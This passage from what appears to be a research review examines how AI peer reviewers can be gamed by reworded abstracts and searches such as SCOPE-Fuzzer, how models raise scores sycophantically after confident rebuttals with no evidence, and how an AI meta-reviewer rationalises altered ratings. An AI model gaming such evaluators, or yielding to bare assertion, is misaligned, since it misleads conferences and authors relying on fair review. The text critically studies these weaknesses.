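Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that better writing was not the main cause of the higher scores, because the rewritten abstracts were slightly less fluent than the originals, as measured by GPT-2's perplexity. But perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a less predictable text can be clearer. For example, "We tested the program on 212 patients at two rural clinics" is harder to predict than "We conducted extensive experiments" but gives the reader more information. The meaning-preserving strategy is better evidence for their claim,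 because it also raised scores and left less room for real improvement.

Rewriting and meaning-preserving paraphrases succeeded more often on human-written papers than on AI-generated ones. Among papers that the reviewer initially scored below 4, overclaiming succeeded more often on the AI-generated ones. One of the four groups in this comparison had only about 12 results, so the pattern may not hold in a larger sample.

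**Journal papers.** The researchers tested only rewriting on the 20 *Nature Communications* articles. The score rose significantly for four articles (20%) with Gemini, by an average of 0.66 points, and for one article (5%) with GPT, by 1 point. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce one success in 20 by chance on average, so there is no evidence that the search worked on GPT. Four or more successes, as with Gemini, would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

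The researchers suggest that the effect was smaller because the articles are about twice as long, so the abstract is only 1.5% of the text. That is plausible, but there were other differences from the test on conference papers. The articles are all in medicine and health, a journal had accepted them, and the AI reviewer used different criteria. Shortening the articles while keeping their abstracts the same would test the explanation directly.

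**Soundness scores.** When a search succeeded, soundness and contribution scores rose more than presentation scores, although the experiments had not changed.

The difference between the scores may not reflect what caused the overall score to rise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, made 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR 2026 papers and had five models review them. For most of these models, changes in the overall score were closely related to changes in the soundness and contribution scores, but only weakly to changes in the presentation score. Any group of papers chosen because their overall scores rose would therefore tend to show the same difference, whatever caused the rise.

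### Whether the gains transfer to other reviewers

An author usually won't know which model a conference uses or what instructions the model is given. Testing the highest-scoring abstract on a different AI reviewer shows whether the search found something that models generally reward or something that only one system rewards.

Kaneko found that between a third and three fifths of the gain transferred to a reviewer not used in the search. Averaged over the five conferences, the original papers scored 2.7, and the winning paraphrases scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with a different one. Some of the transferred gain may be regression to the mean, because ordinary paraphrases also raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points at the four conferences other than ACL, whose scale runs from 1 to 5.

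Li, Zhang and colleagues tried their abstracts on larger models from the same company, on models from the other company, and with much shorter or much more detailed review instructions. Success rates generally fell. The average gain among successes stayed about the same, which the researchers present as a sign that the effect carries over. However, with eight reviews before and eight after, a small rise is rarely significant, so an average over only the significant rises will stay high even if most papers have lost most of their gain. The success rate is therefore the better measure of transfer.

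Both studies suggest that keeping the reviewing model secret would weaken a search without stopping it. Neither study searched for wording that works on several models at once. An author who averaged the scores of three models during the search would probably find abstracts that transfer better to an unknown reviewing model.

### Six kinds of edit and the paper's first score

Chen and colleagues began with fixed edits. They changed the abstracts of 300 ICLR 2024 papers in six ways:

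- using more elaborate vocabulary and sentence structure
- adding detail that isn't essential
- exaggerating novelty and impact
- reordering the argument so that the main contribution stands out
- stressing values such as safety and social good
- hinting at how much effort and difficulty the research involved

Seven AI reviewers then scored the papers. Two were general-purpose models, three had extra training on reviews, and two were systems of several cooperating agents. Across the 42 combinations of edit and reviewer, the average score shift ranged from −0.22 to +0.01 on a ten-point scale. Only six of the averages were positive, and by this measure none of the edits helps an author.

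The result changed when the researchers split the papers by first score. Papers that a reviewer first scored below its average gained in 41 of the 42 combinations, often by about half a point, while the rest lost in all 42. Chen and colleagues call this "stratified vulnerability" and conclude that AI reviewers are easier to mislead about papers they rate poorly. Li, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Their search succeeded for more than half of the papers first scored below 4, but fewer than 30% of those between 4 and 7.

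Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues turned off random sampling, but even a repeatable score can depend on chance details of wording.

In the example of the invented reviewer at the start of this section, all the papers are equally good. Yet after any rewording, papers that first scored 4 gain an average of one point, and the rest lose an average of 0.18 points.

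GPT-4o-mini's scores look very much as they would if the model gave most papers an 8 and rewording moved a few scores away from 8 and a few others back to it. Its most common score was 8. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report for elaborate vocabulary imply that, of every 100 papers, about 16 were in the low group and 84 in the high group. Rises outnumbered falls by about seven papers in the low group, and falls outnumbered rises by about six in the high group, so the two nearly cancel out.

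The full-paper rewrites by Li, Wang and colleagues made claims bolder, stressed the evidence and used more formal language, all at once. The table gives the average score shift with papers grouped first by the AI reviewer's original score and then by the human reviewers' score, which is not used to calculate the shift.

| Original score | Grouped by AI score | Grouped by human score |
|---|---|---|
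| 1 to 3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.88 | +0.20 (fewer than five papers) |

The steep decline almost disappears when human scores define the groups. For papers at the extremes, the direction of the rewrite also mattered less than the first score. Even rewrites that played down a paper's evidence raised the average score of papers that an AI reviewer had first given 1 to 3. If these reviewers were especially open to persuasion about weak papers, making a paper less persuasive should not have raised its score.

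Li, Wang and colleagues say that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale may partly explain the pattern. Their result doesn't settle the matter for Chen and colleagues, because the studies differ in two ways. Li, Wang and colleagues mostly used one review per version, so their scores probably also include random variation. They also grouped papers by human score, which often disagrees with the AI score. Their result therefore shows whether scores are easier to inflate for papers that people consider weak, but not for papers that the AI considers weak.

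Whatever the cause, a low first score gives an author a good reason to try another wording. If the score was partly bad luck, almost any new abstract will probably score higher. Chen and colleagues are right that an author who looks only at an average near zero would miss this opportunity.

### Comparing one version with ten

To find out how much a fixed edit misses, Chen and colleagues wrote up to ten versions of each kind of edit for 93 of the papers and tested them on three reviewers. They then calculated two measures of "undercoverage". The first is the share of vulnerable papers that the fixed version misses, where a paper is vulnerable if at least one version raises its score:

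$$\text{PUR} = 1 - \frac{\text{papers whose score rises with the fixed version}}{\text{papers whose score rises with at least one version}}.$$

The second is the share of successful versions that the fixed version misses:

$$\text{RUR} = 1 - \frac{\text{papers whose score rises with the fixed version}}{\text{successful versions, added up over all papers}}.$$

RUR was between 0.86 and 0.93 in all 18 combinations of edit and reviewer, with an average of 0.90. These values show only that the fixed versions were about as effective as the rest, though Chen and colleagues take them to mean that a fixed edit misses about nine in ten of the effective versions. The fixed version is one of ten, so if it works exactly as often as the others, it will account for a tenth of all successes and RUR will be 0.9. This is true for any success rate above zero, however easy or hard the reviewer is to mislead.

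PUR depends less directly on the number of versions. If the same papers gained with every version, PUR would be 0, because testing the fixed version would identify them all. The published values range from 0.53 to 0.76, so whether a paper gains depends heavily on the wording. A fixed edit is therefore a poor guide to which papers' scores an author could inflate.

However, chance differences in wording alone could produce a high PUR, so a high value does not show that the reviewers respond to persuasion. With the invented reviewer, a single rewording raises the score of 23% of papers, and at least one of ten rewordings raises the score of 71%. Its PUR is therefore $1 - 0.23/0.71$, or about 0.67, close to the study's average of 0.65.

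### What a feedback-driven search adds

Chen and colleagues built their own search, SCOPE-Fuzzer, around the six kinds of edit. A language model first chooses the edit that seems most promising for the abstract, then writes instructions specific to that paper, produces the new abstract and submits the paper for review. If an edit raises the score above that of the first attempt, the next version combines it with another kind of edit; otherwise, the search switches to something different. The program rejects versions that don't meet the limits on similarity and perplexity, and returns the abstract with the highest score.

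Keeping the best of ten tries would raise the score even if the program learned nothing. With the invented reviewer, the best of ten random rewordings gains 0.80 points on average. The search therefore needs to be compared with methods that also get several tries, and Chen and colleagues provide three. One is a short version of Kaneko's paraphrase search. Another writes new versions of a single kind of edit, the hints at effort and difficulty. The third tries each of the six fixed edits once. The table shows the average gain of the best version over the original abstract.

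| Method | Tries | SEA | OpenReviewer | TreeReview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE-Fuzzer | 10 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Kaneko's paraphrase search | 10 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| New versions of one kind of edit | 10 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| SCOPE-Fuzzer | 6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Six fixed edits | 6 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

SCOPE-Fuzzer achieved the largest gains on all three reviewers. With ten tries, its lead over the paraphrase search and the single kind of edit was significant for SEA and TreeReview, but not for OpenReviewer. Its lead over the six fixed edits was significant for all three reviewers, but that comparison is unfair because it sets the best of ten tries against the best of six. When both had six tries, the lead was about half as large.

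Paraphrasing, which is meant to preserve meaning, achieved between half and five sixths of SCOPE-Fuzzer's gain. An author could therefore get much of the possible gain from these reviewers without exaggerating or appealing to sympathy. Hints at effort did better than paraphrasing with TreeReview and about as well with the other two reviewers.

Feedback seems to contribute little. When Chen and colleagues removed it from the search, the gains fell because the program tended to keep making one kind of edit. But for SEA and TreeReview, choosing edits at random worked nearly as well as using feedback, and for OpenReviewer it worked about equally well. The gains seem to come mostly from trying different kinds of edits and fitting them to the paper.

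Li, Wang and colleagues found something similar with written feedback. They had two models rewrite each paper in two passes, either with or without seeing a review of the first version before the second pass. On average, the papers revised with a review scored 0.04 points lower than those revised without one. This suggests that a review's advice adds little to another round of rewriting. The experiment did not choose between competing versions, so it does not show how much an author gains by picking the highest-scoring one.

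Feedback may help more when the search can change more of the paper. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a program rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase descriptions of the method but not change data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, the program read the reviews, chose from more than 20 strategies and kept the revision only if both the scores and the comments were more favourable overall. Across three reviewers (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini), 75.1% of papers gained at least one point out of ten. The average gain was 1.21 points. Unlike the gains reported by Li, Zhang and colleagues, this average includes the papers for which the search failed.

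The most effective strategies repositioned the paper relative to earlier work or expanded the discussion of its results. Polishing sentences and reformatting tables had much less effect. Yang and colleagues also found it easier to make a reviewer praise a paper's strengths than to make it drop a criticism, and attempts to answer criticisms often backfired.

This search raises the same problem as Baumann and colleagues' one-pass rewriting, because rewriting the discussion section can make the paper better. If the invented skin disease paper adds an explanation of why its program fails on darker skin, the data stay the same, but readers learn more about when to trust the program. Restricting the edits protects the evidence from tampering, but it doesn't show that the higher score is undeserved.

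### What a best-of-many result measures

A successful search finds a version of a paper that a particular reviewer scores higher than the original. If fresh reviews confirm the higher score and experts find the science no better, the reviewer has failed an invariance test on that paper, whatever the average effect of rewording. A conference that wants to know whether an author could game its system should look at the search results.

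The average shift after one rewording is more useful to a conference that wants to know whether its scores are fair to authors who don't try to game them. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an author who made one of the six edits would have gained nothing on average, while one who tested ten versions would have gained about 0.7 to 0.9 points. The unfairness comes from this gap, which grows as the second author tests more versions.

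Studies also differ in how many tries they allow, which makes it hard to rank reviewers or search methods across them. Kaneko's search generates 256 paraphrases, the one by Li, Zhang and colleagues usually generates 20, and SCOPE-Fuzzer generates ten. A larger gain in one study might mean a weaker reviewer, a better search or just more tries. Chen and colleagues report the gain after each try, which at least allows comparisons at the same number of tries.

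If the highest-scoring abstract is bold, the reviewer may give higher scores to bold writing, or that version may have scored well because of incidental wording. To find out which, an experimenter could run two searches with the same number of tries, one restricted to bold versions and one to neutral paraphrases, and then score both winners with several other models. If boldness itself raises scores, the bold winners should consistently score higher, while any gain from wording that affects only one model should mostly disappear.

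An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a longer search might have worked. Li, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with about 17 times the budget on one paper for which Gemini 3 Flash had failed to find a significantly better abstract. The original search had raised the paper's score by about half a point, and the larger search raised it by roughly another point.

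## How AI reviewers respond to author rebuttals

Besides editing a paper before review, authors can try to raise its score afterward by answering the reviewers' criticisms. Suppose an AI reviewer objects that the researchers tested their skin disease program only at the three hospitals that supplied its training photographs. The authors might report a new test at a fourth hospital, point to one that the reviewer overlooked in the appendix, or insist that the program works everywhere. The first two replies are good reasons to raise the score, but the third is not, because it adds no evidence.

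### How much a score should change

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, propose a standard for a correct update. A reviewer who sees new evidence after the first review should end up with the score they would have given if the paper had contained that evidence from the start. Let $f(p)$ be the score for paper $p$, $f(p+e)$ the score for a version that includes evidence $e$, and $f(p \rightarrow e)$ the revised score of a reviewer who reads the evidence only in the rebuttal. The correct score shift is then

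$$f(p \rightarrow e) - f(p) = f(p+e) - f(p).$$

An AI reviewer should change its score by as much as the contents of the author's rebuttal justify. A smaller change means the reviewer has stuck too closely to its first score, a bias called anchoring. A larger one means the rebuttal persuaded the reviewer more than it should have. If the rebuttal adds no evidence and corrects no misreading, the score should not change.

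Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested for anchoring in 108 researchers, who all reviewed the same fake paper. One group saw its main result as an animated graph, in which the new method raised an average rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame in which the rating reached only 2.23. After the second group submitted their reviews, the experimenters told them that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores. Blaming a technical fault mattered because reviewers may reasonably mark authors down for a mistake even after the authors correct it.

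The revised scores showed no sign of anchoring. A randomly chosen score from the first group was higher than a randomly chosen revised score 50% of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval is roughly 39% to 61%. Before the revision, the figure for overall scores was 59%, which is within that interval, so the trial could have missed a good deal of anchoring.

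### A confident reply with no evidence

Wang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on AI reviewers, using the same 100 ICLR 2025 papers and two models as in their tests of wording and prestige. After each model reviewed a paper, a program generated a reply that confidently contradicted the model's criticisms but offered no new evidence. The model then scored the paper again from 0 to 10.

Scores rose by 0.42 points on average with Gemini 2.5 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.48) and by 0.65 with GPT 5.1 (0.58 to 0.71). The average rise across both models was 0.53, and no score fell. The rise was about as large for the papers that ICLR had ranked highest as for those it had rejected.

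Wang and colleagues report in the text that 81% of papers gained, but in a figure caption that scores rose in 89% of cases. Both numbers could be right if the 81% counts papers whose scores rose with both models and the 89% counts paper-model pairs. Scores would then not have risen in 22 of the 200 pairs, so between 78 and 89 of the 100 papers would have gained with both models, which is consistent with 81%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so one of the numbers may instead be a mistake.

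The shifts in score were unusually uniform. The widths of the intervals imply a standard deviation of about a third of a point for each model, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 points for the other edits in the study. Nearly every score rose a little. Random variation between reviews cannot explain this, because it would have lowered some scores as well as raising others, so something about the second round of the conversation caused the increase.

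### What the experiment cannot separate

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when someone contradicts it. But their experiment compares only the scores before and after a confident reply. Three more conditions would help identify the cause.

An **empty second turn** would ask the model for a final score without giving it a reply from the authors. Scores might still rise, because the model may take the second request as a hint that its first answer was wrong, or may have learned from published reviews that scores usually stay the same or rise after a rebuttal. If scores also rose by half a point after an empty turn, the confident reply would have contributed nothing to the increase.

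A **polite reply without evidence** would thank the reviewer and acknowledge the concern but report no results. If it raised scores as much as the confident reply did, the model would be responding to getting a reply at all, not to the reply's confidence.

A reply with real evidence would serve as a positive control, which is needed to tell whether 0.53 points is a lot. If a model adds half a point for a bare assertion, it still distinguishes assertion from evidence, though imperfectly, as long as it adds more for a decisive experiment, such as two points rather than the same half point.

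It would also help to know whether the criticisms were correct, because AI reviews contain some false complaints, and a model that withdraws one when challenged has improved its review. If each complaint had a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of reviews with ten complaints would contain at least one false one. But a reply that merely contradicts everything doesn't help the model find the false complaint. An accurate second look should also sometimes reveal a new problem and lower the score, but the score never fell.

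How much a half-point rise matters depends on the review form. In 2025, ICLR allowed only overall scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. A model restricted to those values might have left a paper's score unchanged or raised it from 5 to 6, across the usual line between rejection and acceptance.

Whether a higher score after a rebuttal helps a paper get accepted also depends on what other authors do. If every paper gained the same amount, the ranking would not change, and a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would make the same decisions. Authors who did not reply, or who admitted that a criticism was right, could still fall in the ranking if their papers gained less than others.

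This may partly explain why rebuttals seemed to matter so little in *AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a simulation of peer review with language models as the participants. Removing the rebuttal and the discussion that followed it hardly affected which papers were accepted. Jin and colleagues suggest that the simulated reviewers anchored on their first impressions, or that all the papers improved together and kept their relative positions. Only the second explanation fits easily with the rises that Wang and colleagues found, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

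### How human reviewers change their scores

Human reviewers change their scores less often than AI reviewers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) compares ICLR scores saved when the reviews came out with the final scores. The table shows its results beside those for the AI reviewers.

| | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Average shift | Average rise, where scores rose |
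|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, ICLR 2024 | 17% | 1% | +0.28 | 1.7 |
| Human reviewers, ICLR 2025 | 23% | 1% | +0.37 | 1.7 |
| AI reviewers, reply without evidence | 81% or 89% | 0% | +0.53 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The average shifts are fairly close, but people made large changes to a few scores, while the models made small changes to most. Part of this difference comes from the review forms, since ICLR reviewers could not raise a score by less than a point. The human figures also include reviews that authors never answered. When authors did reply, about 22% of scores rose in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Many of those replies presumably contained evidence, which makes it look worse that the models so readily raised scores without any.

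Scores changed at similar or lower rates at other conferences. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, examined 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, and found that 29.7% of overall scores changed after the rebuttal. Most changes were half a point, the smallest step on that scale, and about two thirds of these half-point changes reached or crossed a boundary that could affect the recommendation. At NeurIPS 2016, only 9.8% of reviews changed in score, according to figures Liu and colleagues collected.

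Lu also warns that some public datasets can mislead anyone comparing AI reviewers with people, because they pair a review written before the rebuttal with only the final score. Lu asked four models to predict scores from the review text. Three seemed more accurate when judged against the final scores than against the original ones, and the choice of scores also changed which model ranked first.

### What the human data say about cause

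A score can rise after a rebuttal for other reasons. Reviewers also read one another's reviews, and area chairs may press them to agree. Kargaran and colleagues found that many scores changed, mostly upwards, within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for most authors to have written a full reply. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) found that replies had a small but significant influence at an earlier language-processing conference, especially on borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended mostly on their first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores.

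The first review may also contain signs that its score will change. *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) studied 73,000 reviewers' scores before and after the ICLR rebuttals of 2024 and 2025. A language model guessed each score from the review's text, with the score removed. Scores later rose in 31.9% of cases where the text sounded more positive than the actual score, compared with 8.3% where it sounded more negative. A reviewer who writes favourable comments but gives a 5 may already be close to giving a 6, so almost any reasonable reply might be enough to raise the score.

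Louis and colleagues then predicted which scores would change in a subset of 6,705 cases that included an exchange between reviewer and authors. Their accuracy was 0.747 using only information from the initial reviews, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.804 when they added the content of the exchange. The exchange therefore contains useful information, but the 0.057 increase doesn't measure its causal effect, because the reviewer's replies may already reveal the decision, for example by thanking the authors for resolving every concern. The most reliable predictors were mostly ways in which rebuttals fail.

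Kargaran and colleagues used a statistical model to relate score changes to the authors' rebuttal strategies, which GPT-4o had labelled. Clarification backed by evidence was positively associated with a score increase (coefficient 0.23), while a generic or vague defence was negatively associated with one (−0.29). The estimates varied too much between runs to distinguish evidence-backed clarification from bare agreement or disagreement (0.19), although the first two results seem consistent with how a good reviewer should respond. The reviewer's first score (−1.01) and the average of the other reviewers' scores (0.55) mattered far more.

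Even if rebuttals with evidence clearly did better, the result would be hard to interpret. Authors can often run a missing experiment and report a good result if their paper is sound. If it is flawed, the same experiment may fail, leaving them with nothing better than a vague answer. Evidence would then be correlated with rising scores even if reviewers changed their minds only after talking to colleagues. Kargaran and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations and make no causal claims.

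Studies of human reviewers can show how often scores change after a rebuttal, by how much and for which papers. To measure the effect of a reply, an experimenter must randomly assign different replies to the same criticism. This is hard at a real conference but easy with an AI reviewer, because the experimenter can copy the conversation after the first review and continue each copy with a different reply.

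### Why contradiction may move a model

Research on sycophancy supports the explanation that Wang and colleagues give, but it also shows that changes labelled sycophantic do not always make a model's answers worse. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, distinguishes between regressive changes (right to wrong) and progressive changes (wrong to right). In a study by Fanous and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, models showed sycophancy in 58% of cases, but the change was regressive in only 15% of all cases.

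In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) separately tested some of the features that can make a reply persuasive. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. The original answer was correct in about half the cases. The table shows how often the models switched to the conflicting answer.

| How the model met the conflicting answer | Originally right | Originally wrong | All cases |
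|---|---|---|---|
| Formal challenge, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 24.1% |
| Formal challenge, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 56.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 53.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 84.5% |

Adding reasoning to a formal challenge made it more than twice as persuasive, even though the reasoning often led to a wrong answer. But a casual, flat assertion with no reasoning was the most persuasive. It did much better than the more hesitant "Are you sure?", which suggests that confidence matters when there is no evidence. Unlike the casual challenges, however, the formal ones told the model to assess the information and take its earlier analysis into account, which alone could have made it more careful.

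The models were also more likely to choose a conflicting answer when it was presented as a formal challenge to their own (56.1% of cases) than when they judged the two answers side by side (43.6%). Seven of the eight models followed this pattern, and GPT-4o mini did the reverse. The reasoning was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from how it was presented.

In every condition, models were more likely to change their first answer when it was wrong. Correctness therefore had some effect on their responses, which is another reason to test AI reviewers on both valid and invalid criticisms. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough guide to reviewing, because an answer either changes or stays the same, while a reviewer can raise its score by half a point without withdrawing any criticism.

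### Recognising an adequate reply

A reviewer can only reward evidence selectively if it can tell whether a reply resolves the criticism. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with Rebuttal Bench, which uses public exchanges between reviewers and authors at ICLR, *Nature Communications* and *eLife*. The model must mark which of the authors' claims resolve the weakness that the reviewer raised. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 out of 100, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 43.5.

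These scores do not represent typical error rates, because Rebuttal Bench has only ten tasks, and Muse Spark itself built them to be hard, over ten rounds with human guidance. The researchers kept the valid version on which Muse Spark scored lowest, which biases its result downwards. Claude Opus 5 played no part in that selection, so its score is more informative. Opus scored 83.1 on a much easier version that Muse Spark built from only a one-sentence instruction. Strong models can therefore recognise many adequate replies but still misjudge difficult ones. The test does not measure whether a model that recognises an empty reply would also leave the paper's score unchanged.

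How AI reviewers respond to rebuttals matters more as authors begin to use models to write them. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes several systems that write rebuttals, including one that checks its evidence before writing. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) infers what a reviewer is thinking, plans a strategy, and then writes a persuasive reply using passages it has retrieved. It is trained using its own ratings of its replies as a reward. If AI reviewers respond to confidence as well as evidence, systems like this could learn to supply whichever is easier to produce.

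### Separating evidence from confidence

An experiment could measure the two effects by combining them in every possible way. The experimenter first needs a criticism that evidence can resolve. One way to get it is to remove a real experiment from a paper, such as the skin disease program's test at a fourth hospital, and keep the papers for which the AI reviewer then complains that it is missing. From that point, the experimenter continues the same conversation in five ways. One is an empty second turn, and the other four are replies:

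| | Tentative | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| **No evidence** | "We think the program may also work at other hospitals." | "The program clearly works at other hospitals." |
| **Evidence** | "At a fourth hospital, accuracy was 80% on 600 photographs, which may address this concern." | "At a fourth hospital, accuracy was 80% on 600 photographs, which clearly resolves this concern." |

The full replies should be equally long, perhaps with neutral background added to those without evidence. People who don't know the experiment's purpose should check that the evidence answers the criticism and that the tentative and confident versions differ only in tone.

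Suppose that three invented AI reviewers produce these average score shifts:

| Second turn | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| No evidence, tentative | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| No evidence, confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Evidence, tentative | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Evidence, confident | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

All three reviewers raise their scores by half a point after a confident reply without evidence, so an experiment with only that condition could not distinguish them. Reviewer A responds to confidence and ignores evidence. Reviewer B adds half a point whenever someone asks again and another point for evidence, regardless of tone. The half-point for asking again is an error, but it doesn't change the ranking if every paper gets a second turn.

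Reviewer C responds to both. To find the average effect of evidence, compare the mean of the two evidence conditions with the mean of the two conditions without it:

$$\frac{1.0 + 1.1}{2} - \frac{0.2 + 0.5}{2} = 0.70.$$

The average effect of confidence is

$$\frac{0.5 + 1.1}{2} - \frac{0.2 + 1.0}{2} = 0.20.$$

Confidence raises the score Reviewer C gives by 0.3 points when the rebuttal offers no evidence but by only 0.1 when it does, an interaction of −0.2.

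Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If the shifts in each condition vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, then with 100 papers the standard error is 0.05 for either average effect and 0.10 for the interaction. The confidence effect of 0.20 would be four standard errors from zero, and the interaction would be two.

The original paper, which includes the experiment, provides the standard that Liu, Jecmen and colleagues proposed. If a fresh review scores it one point higher than the version without the experiment, a reply that restores the experiment should also add one point. In that case, Reviewer B's evidence effect would be exactly right and Reviewer C's would be too small. However, some reviewers barely reacted when Nguyen and Bagci deleted whole experiments sections. A reviewer like that would score both versions almost the same, so by this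 standard the reply should barely change its score, and its failure would be in the first review.

Testing whether AI reviewers correct their misreadings requires a separate set of papers, in which the fourth hospital's results are in the appendix but the reviewer has wrongly complained that they are missing. A reply that names the page should raise the score, even though it adds no new evidence. If the reply is confident but names no page, it should have no more effect than an empty reply.

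## What a meta-reviewer does with edited papers, reviews and rebuttals

A meta-reviewer has more evidence than a reviewer who sees only the paper. Reviewers may already have pointed out a paper's exaggerations, and the paper can disprove a false criticism in a review. Language models already help write meta-reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimates from vocabulary that up to 49% of ICLR 2025's meta-reviews contain a substantial amount of model-written text.

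Li, Li and colleagues ran the main perturbation test of AI meta-reviewers in the second half of their experiment, where GPT-4o acted as meta-reviewer for the 508 accepted ICLR 2024 papers. Almost all their damaging edits raised the overall score. Damaged papers scored up to 0.48 points higher out of 10, and papers with hostile, empty or badly written rebuttals scored 0.07 to 0.17 points higher. Only changing the reviewers' ratings to "strong reject" lowered the score, by up to 1.65 points.

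### Nine edits and three output formats

The model received each paper with all its reviews and the authors' replies. Li, Li and colleagues tried three prompts, which differ mainly in what the model writes before giving its overall score and decision:

- In the score-only format, it writes nothing else.
- In the quality-scores format, it first scores contribution, soundness and presentation from 1 to 4, with short justifications.
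- In the full-form format, it follows ICLR's own form, with a meta-review of about 500 words and explanations of why the score is not higher or lower.

They then gave the same edited texts to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the average shift in the overall score.

| Edit | GPT-4o, score only | GPT-4o, quality scores | GPT-4o, full form | Gemini, score only | Gemini, quality scores | Gemini, full form |
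|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: exaggerated claims | +0.34 | +0.08 | +0.47 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Paper: missing methods | +0.36 | +0.09 | +0.48 | +0.52 | +0.46 | +0.31 |
| Paper: typos | +0.32 | +0.06 | +0.47 | +0.50 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| Reviews: false criticisms | +0.27 | +0.06 | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.17 |
| Reviews: hostile tone | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
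| Rebuttal: hostile tone | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.17 | +0.05 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Rebuttal: empty promises | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Rebuttal: typos | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.04 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Reviews: "strong reject" | −1.65 | −0.01 | −0.58 | −0.45 | +0.03 | −0.14 |

All the GPT-4o shifts were statistically significant, but they affected which papers were accepted less than one might expect from the scores. The prompt follows ICLR's six-value scale, which has no 7, so a rise of 0.34 could mean that 17 papers in a hundred moved from 6 to 8, both of which favour acceptance. In the score-only format, damaging the paper lowered GPT-4o's rejection rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. In the full-form format, the rate fell by 2 to 3 points, and another 5 to 7 papers in a hundred were given an oral presentation, the conference's highest category.

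### Following a "strong reject"

The "strong reject" edit changes every favourable rating a paper received, so it doesn't simulate a single rogue reviewer. The papers had 3.9 reviews on average. The edit leaves the comments and the separate quality scores unchanged, so an edited review might praise a paper, give it 3 out of 4 for soundness and then rate it 1 out of 10.

GPT-4o's rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points in the score-only format, 46 with quality scores and 33 with the full form. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on headline ratings and neglects what the reviewers wrote. They think a good meta-reviewer should recognise malicious reviews and limit their influence, so the score should have stayed the same.

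That standard is too strict, because weighing reviewers' verdicts is part of the job. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) reports that in 2019 ICLR rejected 204 of the 205 papers with an average rating of 4 or less. In data from 2019 and 2021, ranking papers by average rating predicted the decisions with an accuracy of about 0.955 (0.5 is guessing). If a paper's ratings change from 8, 6, 6 and 5 to 1, 1, 1 and 5, its average falls to 2, and a human area chair who saw only the ratings would almost certainly reject it. Compared with that chair, GPT-4o may have reacted too little. Unless it already rejected about half of the papers before the edit, it must have kept accepting many of them afterward.

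However, reviewers who rate a paper 1 normally explain what is wrong with it. An area chair who saw three favourable reviews ending in "strong reject" would suspect a mistake and write to the reviewers. GPT-4o could not write to them, but in the full-form format it could have pointed out the contradiction. It didn't in the one example that Li, Li and colleagues print. The paper's score fell from 8 to 5, and the decision changed from acceptance to rejection. GPT-4o found reasons to fit the ratings, justifying the change with doubts about novelty that also appear in the old meta-review. An area chair could not tell from the new meta-review that the ratings and comments disagreed.

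Kong and colleagues' survey describes a related weakness in models, which are better at combining reviewers' opinions than at deciding who is right. When reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper's contribution, models often write a weak compromise instead of taking a position they can defend.

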